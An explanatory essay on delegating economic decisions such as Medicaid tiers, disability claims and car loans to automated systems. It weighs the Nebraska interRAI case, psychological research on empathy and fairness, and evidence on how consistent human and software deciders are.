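# Automated Economic Decisions and the Role of Human Empathy

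## What is being delegated, and what is empathy?

Automated economic decision-making is the use of software to decide, or largely decide, who receives money, work, credit, housing, insurance, medical care or public support. Governments, banks, insurers and employers use it. Critics object that software cannot feel for the people it affects, who lose the understanding or mercy a human might have shown them. Defenders reply that human feeling favours some people over others and that human deciders often disagree about the same case. The dispute depends on what an institution delegates and which meaning of "empathy" people have in mind.

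*Benefits slashed*, by Destiny Herbers in the Flatwater Free Press, describes one such decision. Doug Straub, a 45-year-old man in Lincoln, Nebraska, cannot speak or walk and eats through a feeding tube. For 20 years the state placed him in its "high" tier of need, and Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, paid for an aide who worked with him alone at his day programme. In 2025 Nebraska's Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new assessment called interRAI. An assessor gathers answers to a long questionnaire, a formula converts them into a number called the case-mix index, and that number determines the tier. Straub's index was 1.06, and the intermediate tier runs from 0.76 to 1.23, so the state moved him down to that tier. His day-programme funding fell by about half, and he now shares one aide with two other people.

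His father, Lehn Straub, read the assessment and found that the assessor had marked wandering, verbal abuse and outbursts of anger as "not present". Doug can do none of these things because he cannot speak, walk or control his movements. Lehn hired an attorney, collected doctors' letters and appealed. When the attorney asked whether corrections would return Doug to the high tier, officials said no, and the appeal failed. By the end of January 2026 the department had closed 107 such appeals without reversing any determinations, though it had adjusted some assessments before a hearing.

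Other people did better under the same system. Of roughly 3,400 Nebraskans who already had funding, about a quarter moved up a tier, more than half stayed where they were and almost 600 lost money. The state also says 717 people have gained access to services since the change. In August 2026, after complaints from families, the state announced that it would hire an independent firm to evaluate its use of the tool (Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services, *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation*, 2026).

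### Decisions, systems and degrees of delegation

A consequential economic decision is one that materially changes a person's access to money, work, credit, housing, insurance, care or public support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The bill also covers education, and it counts materially worse terms as well as outright refusals, so a bank that approves a loan at a very high rate may still have made an adverse decision. It excludes advertising, routine scheduling and activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A false finding of fraud should still count as a consequential decision, because it stops a person's payments as surely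 as a refusal does.

Many kinds of economic decisions can be delegated to automated systems. Benefits offices decide who is eligible and for how much, and lenders decide whether to lend and at what rate. Employers choose whom to interview and what to pay, and insurers set premiums and settle claims. Hospitals choose who gets a scarce bed or organ, and relief agencies choose which households get cash. Some of these decisions divide a fixed supply, so when one patient gets an organ, another goes without. A bank, by contrast, can usually lend to two creditworthy borrowers as easily as to one.

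An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or largely determines it. Some systems apply fixed rules, which people write in advance (if income is below this figure, pay that amount) and the software applies identically to everyone. Anyone who has the rules can check the result, but circumstances the rules don't cover have no effect. Rules with thresholds also produce cliffs, where a small difference changes the outcome. Will Safranek, another Nebraskan, had an index of 1.23, 0.01 short of the high tier. His father listed 49 issues and errors in the assessment, and the department corrected several answers, but his index did not change.

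Other systems produce statistical scores. A model trained on past cases estimates the chance that a new borrower will repay, for example, or that a new claimant is legally disabled. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Cary Coglianese (2021) imagines a system that draws on medical records and awards disability benefits to claimants who pass a set probability. Choosing that probability is a moral decision, because the data cannot settle how bad each kind of error is. Suppose *p* is the chance that a claimant qualifies, *W* the harm of paying someone who does not, and *R* the harm of refusing someone who does. Refusing has an expected harm of *pR* and paying has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, so paying does less expected harm whenever *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *R*). An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment should pay at any probability above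 one quarter, while one that thinks them equally bad should pay only above one half.

Language models are the newest kind. These AI systems are trained on text, and people can question them in ordinary words. New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). That use is clerical, but a caseworker could also give a language model an applicant's letter and the agency's policy and ask for a judgment with reasons. The applicant's account can then affect the result, as it could with a human reader, and so can its wording.

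Delegation means handing a decision to a system, either in full or with a person who reviews its output. In more limited forms, the software only directs staff to particular cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for staff to review. The department says staff will decide every case, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Selection still burdens the people selected, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of the department's reviews turn up a payment error.

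Further along the range of delegation, software prepares the case and a person signs it. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Representative Nikki Budzinski doubted that this safeguard would hold with 600,000 claims pending and fewer examiners to handle them. In a pilot called WISeR, run by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, AI tools help screen certain treatments in six states. Only recommendations not to pay must come from licensed clinicians, as Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, nevertheless alleges that refusals are inappropriately high.

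A person can also have the power to decide but work within limits set by software. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives the example of eCAT, a program that examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use for initial disability claims. It determines the order in which they review the evidence and which options they have at each stage. The agency once changed the software so that examiners could no longer mistakenly base a decision on a particular rule, without changing the published regulation.

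In the most automated systems, the output is the decision, and a person looks at it only if someone appeals. In practice, the degree of delegation depends less on whether a human is present than on what that human is allowed to do. Colorado's legislators call a review "meaningful" only if a trained reviewer considers the primary evidence, does not default to the system's output and has authority to override it. California's regulators set comparable tests, according to the National Law Review. These tests concern discretion, an official's freedom to weigh circumstances and depart from the usual result. Nebraska now requires a supervisor to review every disability assessment before staff complete it. A supervisor who may correct the answers but must accept the index calculated from them has no discretion over the resulting tier.

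### Three things called empathy

The psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. Writers have since used the word for several capacities, and much of the argument about machines depends on distinguishing three of them.

Affective empathy is feeling something of what another person feels while knowing whose feeling it is. A baby who cries because another baby is crying has only caught an emotion, which Singer and Klimecki-Lenz (2014), in *Empathy and compassion*, treat as a precursor of empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks, feels and needs, without necessarily sharing the feeling. Compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is concern for another's welfare and a wish to help. It can arise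 from calmly recognizing that someone is in need, without sharing their feeling.

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy is a poor guide to moral decisions. He gives the example of going to his therapist in a panic that his book will never sell. He wants her to understand his state and care about him, but not to share his panic. That takes cognitive empathy and compassion without affective empathy. A con man might understand Bloom just as well and use that knowledge to rob him. A friend might share the panic so strongly that he only wants to leave the room, a self-centred reaction that psychologists call personal distress. Consistent with these distinctions, Preckel and Kanske (2017) report that sharing another person's emotions and understanding their thoughts rely on separable brain networks, though many social situations call for both.

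In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith described "sympathy" as placing ourselves in another person's situation and feeling a weaker version of what they feel. This is close to affective empathy, though Smith's notion also included sharing the other person's thoughts.

Lawyers who worry about automation also sometimes mean different things by empathy. *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás, 2022) treats it as the ability to relate to others and understand a situation from several perspectives, which is mostly cognitive. Coglianese asks agencies to provide human interaction, listen and express concern, which is closer to compassion, but neither scholar asks officials to suffer along with applicants.

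### Who is affected, and in what way

Applicants have an interest in the outcome, whether it is an aide, a loan or a job. They also have an interest in the process, which means being heard, getting reasons and being able to appeal, and in being treated with respect, as people whose lives matter to whoever is deciding. An institution can serve one of these interests and fail the others. Lehn Straub had two two-hour hearings, so he had some process, but he came away believing that nothing he proved could change the result. The British department withholds some of its selection criteria because it fears that disclosing them would compromise the benefit system, so a claimant whose payments turn out to be correct may never learn why officials chose to review the claim.

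Coglianese argues that American courts have undervalued every aspect of a procedure except its outcome. Their usual test for a fair procedure, from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighs the private interest at stake, the chance of reducing errors and the cost to the government. An accurate and cheap system would easily pass this test even if no one had listened to the person concerned.

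Decisions about one applicant also affect others competing for the same resource. About 650,000 Americans are on waiting lists for the kind of home-care funding that Straub receives, 7 per cent more than in 2025, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Kansas adults and children with disabilities face years-long waitlists for Medicaid waivers* (2026). Advocates told Nebraska officials that copying mistakes in the state's index could give one person nearly $68,000 of care they do not need while someone in need loses the same sum, News From The States reported; the department promised to review the concerns. The 717 Nebraskans who gained access did not necessarily gain it at Straub's expense, because the legislature also put $18 million of new state money into clearing the waiting list.

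Those who pay for benefits are also affected, and may have their own reasons to prefer one kind of error. Under a 2025 federal law, American states with an error rate of 6 per cent or more in food-assistance payments must pay up to 15 per cent of a cost that the federal government usually covers. Michigan, whose rate was nearly 10 per cent, has begun using an AI tool to check payments before issuing them, and checked 17,500 in three months. An attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan fears that the state now has an incentive to deny benefits in error, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Future claimants are affected too. Nebraska defended a further round of cuts as a way to keep Medicaid available to "those who will need it tomorrow", according to KMTV's *Nebraska families fear impact of Medicaid, disability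 service cuts*.

A small invented case puts these interests side by side. A hardship fund has 300 to give this month, and three households apply.

| Household | Left each month after rent | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | A debt deduction takes half of any grant |
| B | 400 | None |
| C | 900 | Writes the most moving letter |

If A received the whole 300, a creditor would take 150 and A would have 350 to live on. The same grant would leave B with 700 and C with 1,200. The fund may also split the money. A fixed rule based on income would not account for the letter, and would account for the deduction only if someone had thought to include it. A caseworker would read all three applications and might be especially moved by C's. How the fund should divide the money depends on the moral principle it adopts.

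### Four objections to losing empathy

Critics who fear a loss of empathy make four separate complaints: relevant facts are left out, a restraint on harsh treatment is lost, no moral agent makes the decision, and the person affected receives less respect.

The complaint about facts concerns cognitive empathy. Someone who imagined Doug Straub's day would see that not wandering is no sign of health in a man who cannot walk. But a human assessor ticked that box. Susan Browne, the mother of two other men whom the state moved down, was having cancer treatment in Houston when the assessor came, and she told Herbers that the department would not reschedule. She found that more than half the answers did not match her sons' needs. People missed these facts before any formula ran. A narrower criticism does apply to the automated part, because once the index existed, nobody had to ask whether it made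 sense.

Compassion, or sometimes a pang of shared distress, can restrain an official who is about to do something harsh. Ranchordás argues that people who struggle with forms used to benefit from officials' occasional leniency towards a first mistake, and that automation removes it. Axios noted that eligible people can now lose their benefits over a slip as small as reporting income differently on two applications. But leniency that depends on which official opens the file is also unequal treatment, and Ranchordás herself does not want regular exceptions. Coglianese adds that offices staffed by people can be cold and sterile too.

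A moral agent is someone who can understand what a decision does to another person and can answer for it. Critics who stress agency hold that somebody must take responsibility for refusing a person care, and that software cannot do so. Greater accuracy would weaken the complaints about missed facts and harsh treatment, but it would not address this objection.

Accuracy wouldn't settle the complaint about respect either. Coglianese quotes the philosopher Amanda Greene's view that government "must be seen to be sincerely caring about each person's welfare". On that view, the hardship fund could send its 300 to the right place and still wrong all three households if nobody had read what they wrote.

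## Does empathy make people share resources more fairly?

People who feel for someone in need are more likely to help that person. The American social psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career establishing this, and Bloom, empathy's best-known critic, accepts it. But when two people have a claim on the same supply, helping one can leave less for the other. *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) reports two experiments on what people do in that situation.

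### Moving Sheri Summers up the list

In the first experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks, which affected those people's welfare. Some participants read a message from a worker in need, Participant C, and the researchers prompted part of that group to feel empathy for C. Supervisors without that prompting tended to follow a principle of justice. Those who felt empathy for C were significantly more likely to favour C, even though they, like the other participants, thought favouritism was less fair and less moral.

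The second experiment concerned Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness. A treatment could ease her pain but not save her life, and she was on a waiting list behind children who had waited longer or needed it more. Participants could move her into a group that would get help at once, knowing that other children would then wait longer. The experimenters told some participants to "imagine how the child feels" and others to "take an objective perspective to what is described". Three-quarters of the first group moved her up, compared with one-third of the second, according to *Feeling No Pain*, The American Scholar's review of Bloom's book.

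That is a difference of about 42 percentage points. Even so, a third of those who tried to be objective moved her, so her story swayed some people without prompting. Batson et al. conclude that compassion for a person and the wish to be just are independent motives that sometimes align and sometimes conflict.

Strong concern for the children makes the ranking unfair only when it is stronger for some than for others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving Sheri up the list would bring her a benefit of 5 and harm the children she passes by a total of 8. Someone who counts every child equally would leave the list alone. Someone who counts Sheri's welfare double would compare 10 with 8 and move her, as would anyone who gives her welfare more than 1.6 times the weight of the other children's. But someone who doubles the weight of every child would compare 10 with 16 and leave the list alone.

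A similar conflict arose in Pennsylvania in 2013, when Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, needed new lungs. Child donors are rare, and national rules offered adult lungs to children under 12 only after adolescents and adults on the list had been considered. Kathleen Sebelius, the federal health secretary, refused to intervene, noting that three other children in the same hospital were in the same condition and that 40 seriously ill Pennsylvanians over 12 were also waiting (MPR News, *Judge's ruling challenges US transplant system*, 2013). After Sarah's parents drew national attention to the case, a judge ordered Sebelius not to enforce the rule against Sarah, and the transplant network entered her in its database a second time with a false birth date.

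Sarah's lawyers argued that the rule discriminated against young children, rather than asking for pity, and they convinced the judge. The network kept the rule but allowed a national board to approve other children for adult lungs case by case, Good Morning America reported. Public sympathy for one child drew attention to a possible fault in the rule, and other young patients could benefit from the exception, but this did not increase the number of lungs.

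### Bloom's case for compassion guided by reason

Bloom generalizes from cases like Sheri's, arguing that empathy works like a spotlight. It makes people more likely to help whoever they focus on, but they can focus on the wrong person, and they overlook everyone else.

Bias partly determines whom people empathize with. Bloom describes a European experiment in which researchers scanned the brains of male football fans while they watched another man receive electric shocks. When the fans believed the man supported their own team, some of the same brain areas responded as when they were in pain themselves. When they believed he supported a rival, that response fell and areas associated with pleasure became active. Bloom also says that people feel more empathy for attractive people than for ugly people, and none for those who disgust them.

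Empathy also does not grow with the number of victims. When Natalee Holloway, an American on holiday in Aruba, disappeared in 2005, the television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the mass killing in Darfur, according to the psychologist Paul Slovic, whom Bloom cites.

People who exist only as statistics get the least empathy. Bloom imagines a vaccine programme that makes one girl fatally ill while saving many other children. Anyone can feel for the girl and her family, but nobody can tell which children would have died without the vaccine, so officials would probably shut the programme down. He thinks something similar happened when Massachusetts ended a scheme of temporary leave for prisoners after one of them, Willie Horton, raped a woman. Analyses at the time suggested that the scheme was reducing assaults, murders and rapes overall.

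Bloom concludes that public decisions would be fairer if people put affective empathy aside. He accepts the philosopher David Hume's point that reasoning alone moves nobody to act, but he thinks compassion can motivate people while they reason about consequences to decide whom to help and how. As evidence, he cites experiments by the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues, in which training in sharing other people's suffering made participants feel worse, while training in compassion made them feel better and act more generously. A review in Prospect notes that he does not demand complete impartiality, which he finds neither plausible nor admirable.

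Nathalie Lagerfeld, who reviewed the book for The American Scholar, objects that Bloom tends to blame empathy for whatever he finds irrational and to credit compassion for whatever he finds reasonable. Bloom discusses the gifts that poured into the affluent town of Newtown, Connecticut, after the 2012 school shooting there. The donors may have shared the families' pain, but they may also have thought that gifts would help the town heal, or wanted to look generous. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the Holloway example. Uneven coverage shows that editors and viewers paid uneven attention, but not that shared feeling was the reason.

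Sheri's case is better evidence because the researchers controlled the instruction, but it complicates Bloom's remedy. Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* explains that imagining how another person feels produces concern for that person. On this account, participants put Sheri first mostly out of compassion, the motive Bloom recommends. Compassion for one child will lead people to move that child up a waiting list as readily as sharing the child's pain will. If Bloom's "rational compassion" would have left the list alone, it would be because of the reasoning.

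### Can people make moral judgements without empathy?

Bloom argues that empathy makes moral judgements worse. The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes a more basic claim in "Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?" (2011), that people can make such judgements without empathy. People condemn many wrongs that have no particular victim to empathise with. Bloom's examples are cheating on taxes and throwing rubbish from a car window.

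Prinz also points out that children can tell moral rules from conventions before they turn three, whereas empathy does not play an active part in moral reasoning until about high school. Defenders of empathy usually cite psychopaths, who lack both empathy and moral competence. Prinz answers that psychopaths have blunted emotions of nearly every kind, so their moral failings may have another cause. Bloom adds that people with autism, whom the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen describes as low in both affective and cognitive empathy, often have strong moral codes and are more likely to suffer cruelty than to inflict it. Researchers dispute whether people with autism lack empathy.

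Prinz holds that moral judgements rest on emotions such as anger and guilt, so his argument does not directly support handing decisions to something without emotions. Whether a machine could be a moral agent is a separate question. His argument is also about telling right from wrong in general. Someone can know that stealing is wrong without imagining anyone's state of mind, but imagining two families' daily lives helps a great deal in judging which would suffer more from losing an aide.

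### Do people give more to one named victim?

Bloom's argument about numbers depends heavily on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person with a name or a face than to many people described only by a total. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) argues that donors rarely calculate how much good their money will do and instead respond to sympathy, so too much money goes to victims they can picture. In field experiments, the researchers taught people about this inconsistency or prompted them to notice it. Donors then gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones, so their giving became more consistent but the total fell.

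The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to a life-saving treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total sum needed in both cases. According to *Compassion Fade*, people reported more distress and compassion for the single identified child.

Later work has undermined these findings. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. Identification therefore explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. In the largest experiment, which had 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004.

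Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which can inflate an average like this. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same experiments to allow for that bias. Their estimate of the correlation was 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. They also ran their own version of the experiment by Small and colleagues and found no sign of the effect. Identifying the victim explained an estimated 0 per cent of the variation in giving, with a margin of error extending to 0.3 per cent.

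A close replication also did not reproduce Kogut and Ritov's result. In it, 1,835 Americans said how much of five dollars they would give to one sick child or to eight, with or without names and photographs. Neither the number of children nor their identification made a detectable difference to the donations or the distress and compassion people reported.

Even when identifying a victim stirs emotion, it may not increase donations. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, showing a child's picture made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. In another experiment, participants read either a description of a hospital's work or a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer. The letter aroused more emotion, but its readers were less willing to give. *The elusive power of the individual victim*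 also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. It suggests that appeals about one victim may work only on some people, perhaps those who think less analytically.

Bloom's claim that laboratory studies show people caring more about one than about eight is therefore much weaker than it looked when he wrote. This criticism applies less to Sheri's case, because donors decide how much of their own money to give, whereas participants in Batson's experiment took a place in a queue from one child and gave it to another. Batson's result still deserves some caution, since it dates from 1995, before psychologists routinely registered their designs in advance. When 474 people each split ten euros with an unknown recipient, taking the recipient's perspective increased their empathy but did not change how they divided the money.

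### Feeling for one side

Other recent experiments find that feeling for one person changes how people treat an unequal split. Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, studied 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12. In one game, a child could accept or reject another child's proposed division of resources. Wang led some children to feel concern for the other child, and they more often accepted offers that left them worse off and more often rejected offers that favoured them. When they could divide the resources as they liked, they gave the other child significantly more. *Social value orientation modulates fairness decision-making in empathic contexts* similarly found that empathy made adults more willing to accept unfair offers. People in both experiments were generous with their own resources, but an official who does the same with public money is giving up someone else's share.

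Empathy may also change what people regard as fair. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* reports a small experiment in which 27 participants judged a 90 to 10 split. When they felt concern for the person responsible, their average rating of its fairness rose from 1.15 to 2.16, and their outrage fell from 6.30 to 4.94. Batson's supervisors favoured C while admitting that it was unfair. If this newer result holds up in larger samples, some biased decision-makers would not see any favouritism to admit, because the split would look fairer to them. A rule that asks officials to report their own favouritism would miss those people.

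The evidence that people favour their own group is stronger than the evidence on numbers. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman repeated earlier work on charitable choices, this time with 1,403 people, and again found a preference for helping one's own group, with an effect of about half a standard deviation. This preference may depend on the kind of decision. In *The Development of Intergroup Cooperation*, children aged 4 to 9 showed no group bias in tasks about fairness. In tasks about care, they shared pleasant things evenly but were more likely to assign something unpleasant to a child from another group. Young boys accounted for most of the difference.

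Batson denies that people feel only for those who resemble them, and evidence of group bias does not prove that they do. He and his colleagues asked female students to read about a volunteer helping Kayla, who was recovering from a badly broken leg. Kayla was a fellow student in one version, and a three-year-old child, a dog or a puppy in the others. On a scale from 1 to 7, the readers' concern averaged 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson thinks that concern for strangers extends the feelings people have for their own children. This is another kind of partiality, and it could put a middle-aged man at a disadvantage if he were competing with a child for the same funding.

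### Correcting sympathy

Eighteenth-century defenders of sympathy knew it was uneven. Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), compares it to eyesight. People feel more for those close to them, just as nearby objects look bigger, and in both cases they learn to correct the impression. To judge someone's character, they take up what Hume calls a general point of view, setting aside their connection with the person and considering his effect on those who deal with him. A man may love his loyal servant more than he loves Brutus, the Roman statesman, without judging the servant the better man. Hume concedes that feelings sometimes don't change, and that people then correct only their words. That may be enough for allocating resources, since a person loses a place in a queue because of what the decider does, regardless of what the decider feels.

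In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith suggests testing a feeling or an action by asking whether an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who is well informed but has no stake in the matter, could go along with it. In Sheri's case, the spectator would have to imagine being in her situation and then in that of every child she would move ahead of.

Smith thought sympathy alone could do little. He imagines a European who would lie awake the night before losing his little finger but sleep soundly after an earthquake had destroyed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of letting those millions of people die to save his finger. Rather like Bloom, Smith says that reason, principle and conscience restrain the man, because benevolence alone is too weak.

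Masterson (2020), in *Against Bloom*, argues that the resemblance is misleading. For Smith, sympathy combines thinking and feeling from the start. A mother who hears her sick baby cry feels a fear shaped by what she knows and the baby does not, and people can sympathize with the dead, who feel nothing. Masterson holds that people need empathy to form a conscience, so they should cultivate it and correct its faults. He argues that suppressing it would damage the moral concepts they reason with. He also asks why a reflective empathy could not do everything Bloom wants from rational compassion.

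Masterson's argument is strongest as an account of how people become moral. It does not show that adults whose conscience is already formed must share an applicant's feelings while deciding on a claim. A caseworker who once learned what hunger means could apply that knowledge calmly to many claims.

The philosopher Michael Slote disagrees with Hume and Smith about how much empathy needs correcting. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he proposes that an action is wrong if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Even fully developed empathy responds more strongly to a child drowning nearby than to a child dying far away, and Slote takes this as a sign that ignoring the nearby child is morally worse. He extends the idea to institutions, whose laws he considers just when they express enough empathic concern by lawmakers for the people under them.

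If Slote is right, some of what Bloom calls bias is moral perception. That is plausible for parents and friends, whom Bloom allows some partiality. It is much less plausible for someone who runs a waiting list, because Sheri's only special connection with the participants was that the researchers had told them her story. The hardship fund's household C, which writes the most moving letter, has the same kind of claim. Slote's test for institutions handles this problem better than his test for individuals, because lawmakers who care about everyone under a law have to include the people further down the list.

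### Can people widen their empathy?

Masterson's proposal is practical only if people can extend their empathy on purpose. Batson showed that people can direct their empathy, at least for a short time, by asking them to imagine Sheri's feelings. The National Humanities Center's *Comments on* (2009), a set of replies to Batson's essay, gives an example involving two groups, in which people who attended a workshop gave more to poor children of the other group.

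In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied empathy in unusually generous people. They compared 176 members of the general population with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to decide where donations do most good.

The effective altruists tended to reason better than the general population, and the organ donors tended to be more empathic. Both groups gave away far more money, on average 15.5 per cent of income for the effective altruists and 10.5 per cent for the donors. Both also viewed giving a lot of help to distant strangers more favourably than giving a little help to someone close. In a task where participants chose between a smaller reward for themselves and a larger one for someone else, at varying social distance,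 the organ donors were more generous than the effective altruists.

Across the whole sample, empathy and reasoning ability each independently predicted more impartial and more effective giving, and people high in both were often the most willing to give that way. Law and colleagues were interested mainly in affective empathy, so the result is direct evidence against the view that sharing others' feelings must narrow concern. But the result is a correlation, and some people may be impartial first and learn to feel for strangers as a result. Kidney donors are also too rare for most benefits offices to staff themselves with them.

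### What a decider without any empathy would lack

There is a good case against relying on affective empathy when one person must rank the claims of others. The football experiment suggests it follows group loyalty, and the training experiments suggest it wears people out. The organ donors show that it can motivate great generosity towards strangers, but an official with a fixed budget needs help choosing among people more than motivation to give. An institution could probably manage without shared feeling when it makes the decision.

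Compassion is harder to do without. Sheri's case is a reason not to limit compassion to whoever happens to be in view, and the remedy may be to extend it to every child on the list. A decider with no compassion would give every child a weight of zero, so Sheri's benefit of 5 and the others' loss of 8 would both count for nothing. It would choose who goes first by whatever else mattered to it, such as cost or speed. A written rule can stand in for compassion, but only if the people who wrote it cared enough to include the right weights.

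These experiments are not evidence against cognitive empathy, and without it the 5 and the 8 are guesses. But a lender could misuse it, as Bloom's con man does, to find out which borrowers will accept bad terms.

Compassion may also make people less willing to sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. In one experiment in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, 508 people considered a transplant that would sacrifice one person to save several. The 87 people (about 17 per cent) who would go ahead scored markedly lower on compassion than those who refused, at 19.9 against 24.5. The two groups did not differ in how readily they took other people's perspectives or in how much distress they felt at others' suffering.

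## When do automated systems allocate better than people?

A rule for ranking sick children protects those at the back of the queue only if people apply it the same way every time. The usual argument for having software apply such rules instead has four premises. First, scarce resources should be allocated by agreed criteria. Second, people apply those criteria inconsistently and with bias. Third, software can apply them more accurately, cheaply and quickly. Fourth, every error harms someone, either the person wrongly refused or the person who goes without because the money went elsewhere. An institution that accepts all four premises but still insists on human deciders is accepting harm it could avoid.

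Coglianese also argues that the thousands of officials who run a national programme can depart from what the legislature intended, through carelessness, self-interest or corruption. An automated system optimises only the objective its designers wrote. If those designers are accountable to the public, he thinks, the system will apply the law as intended more reliably than officials would.

### Fifteen judges in one office

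When the US Social Security Administration refuses a disability claim, the claimant can appeal to an administrative law judge within the agency. Federal law requires each hearing office to assign cases in rotation as far as possible, so judges in the same office should see roughly the same mix of claims. *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts* (2011), by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, uses this to compare judges' decisions from October 2009 to March 2011. Among the 15 judges in the Dallas North office who had each decided at least 100 claims, one granted 7.4 per cent and another granted 90.5 per cent.

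If those two judges had heard the same 100 claims, they would have reached opposite results in at least about 83. If each claim had one right answer, they would have made at least that many mistakes between them, so one of them would have decided at least 41 claims wrongly. Dallas North had the widest gap of the 155 offices TRAC compared, but at the office in the middle of the ranking, in Alexandria, Louisiana, rates still ranged from 28.1 to 70.3 per cent.

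The Social Security Administration was furious, and its *Statement on Second Flawed Report from Syracuse University* (2011) made three objections to TRAC's report. First, Congress gave the judges independence, so variation between them is predictable. Second, hiring 30 per cent more judges produces more outliers at both ends, even if decisions overall are no more variable. Third, some judges hear cases by video from places as different as Anchorage and Puerto Rico, so TRAC should not have compared them with judges in ordinary offices.

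Judges' independence explains the variation, but it does little to help a claimant assigned to a strict judge. The point about new judges is a stronger objection to TRAC's claim that disparities had grown since 2005–06 than to the gaps themselves. Even after TRAC excluded the quarter of judges with the highest rates in each office and the quarter with the lowest, the rest differed by 17.8 percentage points in the typical office. The point about video hearings does not affect Dallas North, where TRAC compared judges within one office.

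*Social Security Disability* (2017), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, estimated how differently judges would treat similar disability claimants. It modelled decisions from 2007 to 2015, holding constant the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office and many other factors. A typical claim's chance of success could still differ by as much as 46 percentage points from one judge to another, even leaving out the most extreme judges. The gap narrowed by 5 points over the period, and officials credited training and quality checks. Claimants represented by a lawyer or relative won at nearly three times the rate of those without representation, although representatives may also prefer to take on stronger cases.

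In fiscal year 2023, allowance rates among judges with substantial caseloads still ranged from 6 to 95 per cent, and one office had a judge at 91 per cent and another at 21, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). The inspectors examined the 24 judges with the most extreme rates. For most of them, the agency's Appeals Council agreed with more than 70 per cent of the decisions it checked. But the council considers only whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion. Two judges could reach opposite decisions on the same claim and both meet that standard.

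This evidence supports the premise that people are inconsistent, but it does not establish that software would be more accurate, because a program that refused every claim would be perfectly consistent. Testing accuracy requires giving people and software similar cases and comparing the results.

### Car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes an experiment at one of the ten largest American car lenders. After introducing automated underwriting in 2013, the firm sent each application at random to either the software or a human underwriter to decide whether to lend and on what terms. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The software's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and were 6.8 per cent less likely to end in default.

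In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software do about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people fall behind as loans become riskier and more complex. The underwriters' motives seem to have mattered as well. The lender restricted risky loans above 125 per cent of the car's value, and human underwriters, who compete for dealers' business, favoured risky borrowers just under that limit. Among loans just under the limit, those underwritten by software had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those underwritten by people.

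Here "better" means better for the lender. The software charged borrowers interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher on average. Profits and defaults also describe only people who got loans, so they leave out applicants who would have repaid but were refused.

The experiment took place in ordinary times, while Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examines automated lending before and after the pandemic arrived. At the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, software was much more likely to make the decision once a borrower's credit score passed certain cutoffs. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are otherwise similar, so Khoei could use 179,968 loans to estimate how the software affected defaults. Before the pandemic, it had no significant effect. After it began, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

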